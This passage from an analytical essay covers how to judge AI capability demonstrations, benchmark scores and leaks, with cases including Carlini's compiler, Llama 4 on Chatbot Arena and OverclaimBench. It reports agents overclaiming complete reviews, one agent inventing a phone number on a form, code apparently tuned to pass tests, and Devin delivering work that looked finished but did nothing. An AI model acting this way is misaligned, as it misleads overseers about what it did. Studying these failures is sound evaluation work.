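Two demonstrations from early 2026 were much easier to check because the code was public. In the first, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents worked for two weeks and cost just under $20,000. They produced 100,000 lines of code that could build the Linux operating system and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

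Carlini reports that most of the human effort went into the tests and the harness that kept the agents on course. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in Linux, Carlini wrote a tool that compiled most of the system with GCC, a long-established compiler, and only the rest with the new one, so that each agent could look for a different bug. That method works only when somebody has already built a good version of the program. Carlini also disclosed that the new compiler relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, that its own linker (the tool that joins compiled pieces into a finished program) was still buggy, and that the demonstration video used GCC's linker.

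Outside tests confirmed the warning about the linker. harshanu's *CCC vs GCC* compared the two compilers on Linux and on SQLite, a widely used database. According to mindaslab's summary of that comparison, also titled *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the new compiler handled every C file in the Linux kernel, the core of the system, but could not link them. Its version of SQLite gave correct results but ran between 737 and 158,000 times slower than GCC's. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* tested a smaller program. The new compiler's version gave correct output and took 2.76 times as long to run as GCC's optimised version. It was 12% faster than GCC's unoptimised version, although Carlini had said it would be slower. A demonstration using only SQLite or only the smaller program would have given a badly wrong idea of the compiler's speed.

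Chris Lattner, who built Clang, one of GCC's main rivals, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He judged the new compiler to be real progress, roughly what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project. Several design choices seemed to him to be aimed at passing the tests, so the compiler would probably do badly on programs unlike those in its test suite. Lattner works at an AI software company and has some reason to welcome such results, which makes his criticisms more credible.

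The second demonstration came from Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. Hundreds of its agents wrote a web browser of about a million lines in a week. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) put the cost at $10,000 to $50,000. The browser could lay out and draw real web pages, but they judged it far from production quality, and one user who tried to build it from the published code reported 32 errors. The compiler also had a basic failure. The first entry in its public list of problems is headed "Hello world does not compile", referring to the program beginners traditionally write first.

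Kapoor and colleagues blame the disputes over both projects on vagueness about what the trials were measuring. Both projects are strong evidence that agents can work productively for days on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that agents can produce software people can rely on. Enthusiasts compared the compiler with what AI could do before, while critics compared it with what a good compiler engineer would deliver, and both comparisons were fair.

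### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues use the term open-world evaluation for a trial in which an agent attempts a long, messy, realistic task. The trials are few, people may step in when something irrelevant blocks the agent, and the evaluators read the record of what the agent did instead of relying on a score. Kapoor and colleagues ran one, asking an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

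The agent needed about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The whole trial cost about $1,000, but development and submission accounted for only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without prompting, it reorganised these checks and cut their cost from $35 an hour to $3.

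People stepped in five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or software failures. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent had lost track of login details the team had already given it. According to the logs, the agent also invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one, which nobody noticed at the time. Apple approved the finished app even though its sound switch does nothing, so approval is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

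This was one run, and by the earlier arithmetic one success rules out little. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the trial also couldn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. But Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether app stores should prepare for a flood of submissions from agents, and reliability hardly matters to that question. Even if only one app in twenty were accepted, a spammer would pay about $500 per accepted app, excluding the costs of setup and of waiting for Apple's answer.

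From this trial and earlier ones they draw six recommendations for anyone who runs such an evaluation:

1. State which capability the trial measures and what would follow from a success.
2. Let people help with incidental obstacles, but record when, why and how they did so.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Monitor the run automatically as it happens, so that somebody can catch things like the invented phone number.
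5. Do dry runs first, to find faults in the setup.
6. Report the cost along with the result.

The fifth needs some care, since a presenter could keep rehearsing until the system succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues disclosed their two dry runs and stopped both before submission. A presenter who rehearses the whole task should count each rehearsal as a try.

They argue more broadly that the best case deserves attention in its own right. Benchmarks need many cheap, repeatable tasks, so they seldom show what an agent could do with $20,000 and two weeks. A capability that appears only under favourable conditions today may soon be widespread, and a government or an app store that waits for proof of reliability loses the time it needed to prepare. Carlini's experiment serves the same purpose. Earlier models had failed at successive stages of the same project. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working compiler,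 but it still couldn't compile any large real program.

Devin's later history supports the argument. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page that tracks the agent's public work, counts 83,590 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) over eight weeks from late August 2026, and developers merged 70.4% of them. The merge rate doesn't measure quality, because 87% of the merged changes had no recorded review beforehand. Still, people don't usually adopt code on that scale from a tool that rarely works. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) reports revenue running at $492 million a year. The company has an interest in that figure, but its new investors had good reason to check it. Brown was right about the Upwork video, but anyone who took his debunking as a reason to ignore coding agents made a bigger mistake than the people who believed the video.

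A demonstration is an early warning only if the AI did the hard part, and at Tesla's Optimus event people apparently did much of it. A best-case demonstration shows that something has become possible, but not when it will become routine. To estimate that, an evaluator needs other evidence, such as the results of successive models on the same task.

### When the agent reports on itself

A presenter who trusts an agent's account of its own work can mislead an audience without knowing it. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured how often such accounts are wrong in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Their test, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a set of files to review, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and asks it to report how it scoped the review. The researchers then compare the agent's final report with the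 record of which files it opened. They marked leniently, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it.

The researchers tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file unread, although every set of files was small enough for the model to take in at once. Of these incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In most of those reports, the agent stated that the review was complete, and in the others it didn't mention the unread files. About 55% of all runs ended in a misleading report, but the 80.4% is easy to misquote as that figure. Among incomplete runs, the rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, a model related to Sol.

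The false reports concealed real failures. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents required to delegate work to subagents opened more files, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they were no more honest about it.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made that family of models look worse. But the results do show that an agent's closing message is poor evidence that the work took place. The Answer.AI team had seen a similar problem with Devin, which produced a colour theme for a web page that looked finished but turned out to do nothing when somebody tried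 to change it.

### Questions to put to a demonstration

A presenter with nothing to hide can answer most of these questions in a few minutes. If there is time for only one, the evaluator should ask the last.

- What did the system do, in one plain sentence, and what else does the presenter hope the audience will infer?
- How many times did the team try, rehearsals included, and who picked the try on show?
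- Is the film uncut and at true speed, and does it show the inputs the system really received?
- What did people contribute before and during the run, including hints, tests, repairs and remote control?
- Who chose the task, and does a finished solution already exist that the system could have learned from or checked itself against?
- What did the success cost, counting failed tries and staff time?
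- Who judged the result, and did they examine the work itself or only the agent's report of it?
- Can an outsider repeat the demonstration on a task of the outsider's own choosing, or, as with Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos models, can only approved partners try?

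## How far can a published benchmark score be trusted?

A benchmark score leaves fewer questions open than a demonstration, because the benchmark's makers choose the tasks and scoring rule before the model attempts them, and outsiders with access to the model can often rerun the test. A developer that invented a score would risk exposure, and few seem to try. Readers have more reason to question why the developer reported that score out of many possible ones, and how the developer interprets it.

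GPQA Diamond is a widely used set of hard multiple-choice science questions, about 90% of them in chemistry and physics. A score of 85% means that a model picked the right answer to 85% of the questions. If the developer adds that its model reasons like a scientist, that is a separate claim, and rerunning the test can't confirm it.

A developer can also raise a benchmark score without making anything up. It can pick benchmarks that suit its model, or choose the harness and reasoning effort, as OpenAI did for ARC-AGI-3. It can test a different checkpoint from the one it releases, or try many variants and report the best. It can train the model on tasks that resemble the test, and the test questions may end up in the training data. Most of these practices can be innocent, since every developer has to choose some benchmark, harness and checkpoint.

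### Choosing the benchmarks

If two models are equally good and luck alone decides which one leads on each of 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten. If both developers publish only their wins, customers will see two tables, each showing a different model leading on every benchmark, and all the scores will be correct.

Outsiders seldom see the results a company leaves out, but they can study the ones it shows. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these releases, 112 highlighted at least one benchmark, and together they used 231 different ones. Of those benchmarks, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a mathematics test called AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed,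 and the tenth most popular appeared in 24.5%.

The 63.2% is a share of benchmarks, not of published scores, so an obscure test that appeared once counts as much as AIME 2025, and a reader of announcements will see the common tests more often than the figure suggests. Developers also have honest reasons to report different benchmarks. Some models produce images or sound instead of text, and 28.1% of the benchmarks were new that year, which gave rivals little time to adopt them. The count by Baack and colleagues shows that announcements are a poor basis for comparing models, but it can't show whether developers hid bad scores, because the researchers had no access to unpublished results.

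LiveCodeBench's developers describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai listed it under reasoning, and xAI moved it from coding to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A company can therefore use the same kind of score to support whatever theme it chooses for a launch.

Developers also write some of the tests. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that companies had wholly or partly created and used on their own models, and OpenAI alone highlighted ten of its own. As in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of the lenient test, a developer can gain an advantage through the test's design before anyone runs a model. But the developer may also know the subject better than anyone else, so the test's origin is a reason to examine the questions rather than ignore the result.

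Developers seem to keep citing a benchmark after its faults are known. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and found that published research directly conflicted with the official answers to about 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions. A model that answers these questions correctly may lose marks, so small differences between high scores mean little. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the exam came after the review.

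The study covers only one year and leaves out system cards, where developers often report less flattering results. Only one researcher assigned the benchmarks to categories, although the other two reviewed the choices.

### Llama 4

The clearest case of a company testing one model and releasing another involves Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. A model that leads another by 20 points wins about 53% of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points wins about 64%.

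In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, and one of them, Maverick, immediately ranked second on a leaderboard. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because Maverick seemed worse to them than lower-ranked models. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality", which was different from the one they were using.

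LMArena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry, whose name ended in "Experimental", was a customised model. LMArena also released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard, and changed its policy.

Forlini recounts that Meta denied reports that it had artificially boosted its scores by using an internal version. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who was leaving after years as Meta's chief AI scientist, contradicted that denial in a Financial Times interview. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes him admitting that "results were fudged a little bit". Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, quote his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better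 results". According to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*, LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had been "really upset" and had lost confidence in everyone involved.

Using different variants of a model for different benchmarks can mislead readers even if each score is accurate. Suppose a chatty variant wins votes and a careful one does well in exams. A table that lists the first variant's votes beside the second's exam results describes a combination of strengths that no available model has.

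LeCun had some reason to speak badly of Meta, since he was leaving to start his own company and was openly critical of how Meta had run its AI work. But LMArena had already confirmed the substance of his claim for its own leaderboard. It is less clear how far the practice extended beyond that leaderboard. When the research group Epoch AI ran Maverick on GPQA Diamond, the model scored 67%. Meta had claimed 69.8%, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

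### The best of many variants

Meta also had many versions to choose from, and choosing among them can inflate a score even when the company releases exactly the model it tested.

Suppose ten variants are equally good and measurement noise has a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of scores land within 10 points of the truth. The best of the ten will typically look about 15 points better than it is. This is because the highest score falls below a given level only if all ten scores do. For that to have a 50% chance of happening, each score needs a 93.3% chance of falling below the level, since 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. On a bell curve, 93.3% of results lie below the point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 15 points. With 27 variants, each score needs a 97.5% chance, and the winner looks about 20 points too good.

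The inflation from reporting only the best variant grows slowly with the number tried. Going from 27 variants to 54 adds about 3 points, so a reader needs only a rough idea of how many the developer tested. Noise matters more, because halving it halves the inflation. The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's practice of reporting "the maximum at any effort". If a model were equally good at all six effort levels, its best score would be too high by about 1.3 times the noise in a single run.

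*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) is the main attempt to measure this practice. From January to March 2025, its researchers used Chatbot Arena to ask unnamed models who had trained them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta before the release of Llama 4, and ten to Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for images brings Meta's total to 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. The counts are approximate because models sometimes name the wrong maker.

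"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best. With 20 variants of differing quality, the best one scored about 50 points above the average. LMArena first responded to an earlier version of the simulation, which showed a gain of 100 points.

They also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of a model from Cohere, a smaller developer. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Cohere was involved in the study and competes with Meta and Google, so it also has a stake in the dispute.

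LMArena rejected much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It put the advantage from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that this fades as new votes arrive. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it added that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed. LMArena also argued that picking a better variant is different from picking a lucky one, and that helping developers find better variants is part of a benchmark's job.

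The two sides disagree less than they seem to. With 3,000 votes, the noise in a score is about 6 points. For 50 identical variants, the exact version of the calculation above puts the winner's score about 14 points too high, close to LMArena's 11. The larger figures come from variants that differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 will score about 47 points above the average, and only about 4 of those points will be luck, so LMArena is right that most of a large gain would be genuine.

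But the developer has gained a model that pleases Arena voters, which may not be what a customer wants. A developer that enters 27 variants also has an advantage over one that enters a single model, even if the rules allow both to do the same. In response to the experiment with identical copies, LMArena pointed out that their margins of error overlap. They do, as expected when the same model is tested twice. But a developer that can choose which score to publish will still choose the higher one, which in this experiment ranked four places above the other.

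Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address the unpublished scores. Publishing them would let outsiders make the correction themselves and see how well each developer's models do on average.

If the site restarts the vote count after the developer has chosen a model, it removes the advantage from luck, because the new score is as likely to be too low as too high. If it keeps the old votes and adds an equal number of new ones, half of that advantage remains. LMArena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tests exactly ten can avoid the label and, with 2,000 votes for each, still expect luck to add about 12 points to the winner's score.

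### Training towards the test

A developer can also change its models, though this takes more resources than choosing among finished ones. *The Leaderboard Illusion* includes an experiment with three versions of a small Cohere model. Chatbot Arena conversations made up none of the final training data for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The researchers tested all three on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the Arena, with an AI model judging their answers against those of a Llama model.

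| Share of Arena material in training | Wins against the Llama model | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the exam score didn't improve. The training seems to have taught the model to answer Arena questions in a way the judge rated highly, without adding to its knowledge. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result doesn't show that scores on the real leaderboard would double. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but it gives less reason to doubt that the training would raise leaderboard scores, because the researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena's own rankings.

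Developers also differ in how much of this data they can get. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site. Of the questions visitors asked in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January, so a company that sees one month's questions knows something about the next month's.

In the extreme case, contamination, the model has trained on the test questions themselves, and Branford and Kraft explain that its score may then reflect memory rather than ability. They also describe a milder form, in which developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test, as many people suspect they do for the coding benchmark SWE-bench. It is hard to say where this becomes a fault, because SWE-bench consists of real bugs, and a model that has practised on thousands of similar ones may well be better at fixing them. Its score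 is then accurate for familiar kinds of repair but a poor guide to unfamiliar ones.

Rerunning the same test doesn't detect either problem, since a model that has memorised the answers will reproduce them for an independent tester too. An evaluator needs new questions of the same kind, or a comparison with benchmarks that developers had no reason to train for.

### How Astra's launch figures changed

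The benchmark scores in a launch announcement can change after publication. OpenAI posted its announcement of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, took it down, and put it back up with different numbers. Forlini compared archived copies of the page and found that some figures were still changing the next day.

| Figure | First copy, 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | Next evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
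| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (internal version), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |

Several changes made Astra look better. Its hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, halved for a time. Its lead on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, widened when the other models' scores fell. Its score on a coding test rose from 57.7% to 57.9%. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave its ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, lower than the figure in the published post.

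Other changes went against OpenAI's interest. Sol's score on ExploitBench doubled, which made the new model's advance look smaller. On HealthBench Professional, a medical test, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 56.6% to 58.1% and Claude Opus 5's from 54.5% to 56.4%.

OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its "best estimate of available model performance". It also said it might restore Sol's 5.5%, because the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. OpenAI first blamed the post's disappearance on a bug in its publishing system, then on an internet outage, and finally said that it couldn't disclose the reason but that it had nothing to do with the scores.

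Noise is a good explanation for the changes in the mathematics scores. All the FrontierMath percentages in the table fit a test of 41 problems, of which Astra solved 40. On such a test, Fable's drop from 87.8% to 78% is a difference of four problems, and its later recovery is a difference of two. A model that solves 34 of 41 problems could have a true success rate from about 69% to 91%, so neither change is strong evidence that Fable's ability changed.

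Noise explains the changes in the hallucination rates less well. Both models' rates fell together by two to three points, and both later returned to exactly their old values. That looks more like a switch between two versions of the test, or two ways of scoring it, than a new run. A two-point change is also large when the rate is only 4%. For a few hours, readers would have thought that Astra made things up about a fifth as often as Sol, rather than about a third as often, as the figures showed before and after.

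Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun tests under different conditions and that doing so helps its marketing. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by the changes, because the model and the test settings often shift in the last days before a launch. Chen would like companies to report what has changed when they revise a score. One sentence of this kind would have settled the question of the hallucination rates. The scores changed in both directions, which is some evidence against a plan to flatter Astra, but OpenAI gave the least explanation for the figures that changed most.

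### What independent checks found

Despite these concerns, the best direct check suggests that a careful reader need not subtract several points from every score a developer publishes. In that check, Epoch AI took the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared the published GPQA Diamond score with the result of its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Epoch AI's standard error |
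|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67% | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

Chance could easily explain each of the differences. The Mistral score isn't strictly self-reported, since a third party produced it and the company endorsed it. The other seven scores exceed Epoch AI's results by 1.1 points on average, which is also within the noise. An evaluator who subtracted five points from every published score as a precaution would have underestimated all eight models.

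The comparison could detect a developer overstating its score only if the gap was at least about four to six points. It covers one test and one model per developer, with models from 2023 to 2025. A clever harness can also raise scores less on multiple-choice questions than on long tasks with tools, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show how large that gain can be. Because Epoch AI used the same questions as the developers, any contamination would have raised both sets of scores alike.

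Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for problems that a rerun would not reveal. Their method, which also underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmarks into one number per model. It gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is an S-shaped function of *a*(*C* − *D*). A model is expected to score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. They used the values that best fit 1,324 published scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

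To test for gaming, they compared nine benchmarks on which at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score with ten on which none had. A published score suggests that developers had a reason to optimise for that benchmark. They used only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the two groups would be about equally hard, and estimated every model's capability separately from each group. If developers had trained towards the popular tests, or reported scores selectively, their models should look more capable on the first group.

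They did look more capable, but only by 0.12 units. To see whether chance could explain this, Ho and colleagues repeatedly divided the same benchmarks at random and measured the gap each time. The probability that a random division would produce a gap as large averaged 0.22 and was at least 0.1 in every version of the calculation, so the result is not statistically significant.

Ho and colleagues call 0.12 units a sixth of a year's progress. That fits the faster rate of 0.69 units a year that they find from April 2024 onwards. At their main estimate of 0.55 units a year for the best models, 0.12 units is closer to a fifth of a year's progress, or about two and a half months. At either rate, gaming can't account for much of the progress that benchmarks have recorded, unless the test missed most of the gaming.

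The study may have missed some gaming of benchmarks. With only 19 benchmarks, a gap that is not significant could still be real, and the true gap could be larger than 0.12. The study put a benchmark in the first group if it had even one published score, which is a crude sign that developers had trained for it. Training for a popular coding test may also raise scores on an unpopular one, which would hide the effect. The researchers avoided collecting results from models heavily optimised for one benchmark, which makes sense for measuring general progress but removes some of the worst cases. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employs two of the five authors, so a finding that developers don't game benchmarks suits the sponsor. The researchers published their code, though, so a sceptic can repeat the analysis with other groupings.

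Averages over many models are also weak evidence about any one developer. Neither check would have caught Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena, because Maverick's exam score was sound and the Arena was not among the 38 benchmarks. Even if the effect of gaming is small compared with several years of progress, it can be large compared with the gaps between competitors. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 stood only 0.14 units above its predecessor o3, and the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of one another. A developer that alone gained 0.12 units by gaming could pass several rivals without having built a better model, though the order would stay the same if every developer gained that much.

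## How much do leaks and endorsements add?

Independent checks like Epoch AI's take time, and many people form a view of a new model before anyone has run one. They rely on leaks before the launch and endorsements at launch. Many leaks consist of the company's own words, and many endorsers know only what the company showed them. Both still persuade people because they seem independent of the company. Readers assume that the company didn't want the leaked information out and that the endorser had no need to speak.

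### Leaked scores and published scores

| Model and test | Leaked | Published by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, GPQA | 87–88% | 87.5% |
| Grok 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 35%, or 45% with extra computing power | 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools, 44.4% for the Heavy version with tools |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Claude Mythos, coding | "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, against 80.8% for Opus 4.6 |
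| DeepSeek V4, SWE-bench Verified | 83.7% (invented) | 80.6% |

In early July 2025, TestingCatalog's *Grok 4 benchmarks leak with 45% score on Humanity Last Exam* reported scores found in xAI's documentation. The site wasn't sure whether they were real results or placeholders. xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9. The GPQA score reported in Beebom's *Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Models Set New Benchmark Records* was within the leaked range, and Epoch AI's own run later came within a point of that score.

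The leaked Humanity's Last Exam scores matched the published ones less closely, because the leak omitted the test conditions. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* gives the three published results in the table. The leaked 45% is close to the score of Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on each problem. The leaked 35% matches neither score for the ordinary model. It may have come from an earlier checkpoint or from a different selection of questions. The selection can change a score considerably. On xAI's launch page, *Grok 4* (2025), Heavy scores 50.7% on the exam's text-only questions, over six points more than on the full set.

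TestingCatalog compared the 35% with 26% for the best earlier model, a lead of nine points. *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* (The Decoder, 2025) gives figures without tools in which Grok 4 led Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by less than four points. So the leak was probably genuine, but anyone who relied on it would still have overestimated the advance.

The Gemini 3 Pro leak was much more reliable. On November 18, 2025, somebody found the model card, Google's technical summary of the model, on a Google server. BGR's *Gemini 3 Pro Benchmark Scores Leaked Before Launch* (2025) sensibly warned that Google might still change the scores. Google launched the model the same day, and Pichai's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* repeats eight of the leaked scores unchanged.

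For a few hours before launch, the leaked model card gave readers a comparison that the launch post would leave out. The card showed Gemini 3 Pro slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of SWE-bench's bug-fixing tasks. The launch post compares the same score only with Google's previous model. But Google also chose the rivals on the card, and *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025), which transcribes it, notes that GPT-5 Pro was missing. When Google included GPT-5 Pro in a chart at launch, Gemini's lead on Humanity's Last Exam shrank from 11 points to about seven.

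### A leaked announcement is still an announcement

The Claude Mythos leak of March 2026 contained much stronger language, and the parts that reached the press included no scores. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search. One of them, a draft blog post, described a model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond.

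Anthropic's leaked warning about its new model came from a draft post that already had headings and a publication date, so it was written for the public, though an unpublished warning can sound like a confession. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post that differed only in the model's name, Mythos or Capybara. In both, Anthropic said it had chosen the name to evoke "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas". That explanation suits Mythos better than Capybara, and Anthropic's staff were evidently still choosing a brand.

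Suppose Anthropic would have written "far ahead" whether the model was far ahead or only somewhat ahead. Then someone who read the phrase on Anthropic's website would learn little about which was true. Someone who read it two weeks early on an unsecured server would learn no more, because the people who drafted it were writing for the public either way. An authentic leak of marketing copy proves what the company planned to say, but adds no evidence that the claim is true.

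A leaked document can be better evidence if its author never expected outsiders to see it. An engineer who tells a colleague that the model keeps failing a test has no customer to impress, though there may be a manager to impress. It helps to ask whom the author was writing for, since a document's being leaked doesn't settle that.

The Mythos files did contain news about Anthropic's plans. The company had finished training the model, intended to start with a small group of customers, and expected it to be "very expensive" to use. A seller gains little by admitting a high price, so that part was credible, but it would have been just as credible in a published post.

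Fortune then asked Anthropic for comment, and a spokesperson called the model "a step change". This confirmed that the draft was authentic. Because the draft and the comment both came from Anthropic, the comment added no independent evidence that the model was powerful, though it may have seemed to. The scores that the company published in April, reported in Ben's Bites' *Anthropic says Mythos Preview achieves 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified*, fit the draft's language about coding. Outside testers would have to determine whether the model lived up to the warning about hacking.

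Whether this leak was deliberate hardly affects the estimate, because the claims about the model were Anthropic's own either way. Companies sometimes benefit from leaks, though Anthropic blamed this one on human error.

### Invented leaks

In February 2026 a screenshot on X showed DeepSeek's unreleased V4 model scoring 83.7% on SWE-bench Verified, ahead of every American model it listed. BestHub's *DeepSeek V4 Benchmark Leak Fuels Talk of a New Coding King* explains how readers discredited the screenshot. It also showed 99.4% on AIME 2026, a mathematics test, which is impossible because the official score is the number of correct answers out of 120, and 119 correct answers is 99.2%. Jaime Sevilla, who directs Epoch AI, also denied that anyone had evaluated V4 on FrontierMath's hardest problems, for which the screenshot showed a score. Kilo Code's *DeepSeek V4* traced the 83.7% to a deleted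 Reddit post and a tweet.

DeepSeek reported 80.6% when it released the model, according to the news site ForkLog, so the invented score was off by only 3.1 points. The 35% score for Grok 4, which was probably genuine, was further from both of that model's published scores. Anyone who follows the field can guess the next model's score by adding a little to the current record, so a roughly correct leak doesn't prove that the leaker had inside information.

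Even a genuine leak of DeepSeek's results would have made V4 Pro look better than it was. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's own suite, which was fixed in advance and included unpublished tests, V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. An American agency may prefer to find an American lead, but CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result and reported that V4 was cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

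Some forgers don't even bother to guess plausible scores. In April 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, complained that viral leaks often aren't even close to realistic scores on GPQA, where recent models score above 90%. Blockchain.News' *Benchmark Accuracy Controversy* (2026) reported the complaint but wrongly treated 90% as unrealistic, citing 2024 scores of 51% to 59%. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 91.9% five months earlier. Readers who judge plausibility by two-year-old scores will reject true claims along with false ones.

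Forgers also invent reasons to doubt leaks. Days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its coding tool. A screenshot then circulated of a supposed company statement, headed "We Leaked Nothing", saying that both leaks were an April Fools' prank made of fake documents and fake code. One X user who shared it also claimed that the model and its benchmarks were made up. *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code Was NOT An April Fools'* (Thompson, 2026), a fact-check for Lead Stories, found no source for the statement. Anthropic confirmed that the code leak was a mistake, and it had already sent GitHub a legal demand to remove the code, which it would have had little reason to do if the code were fake.

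### Why leaks as a class look reliable

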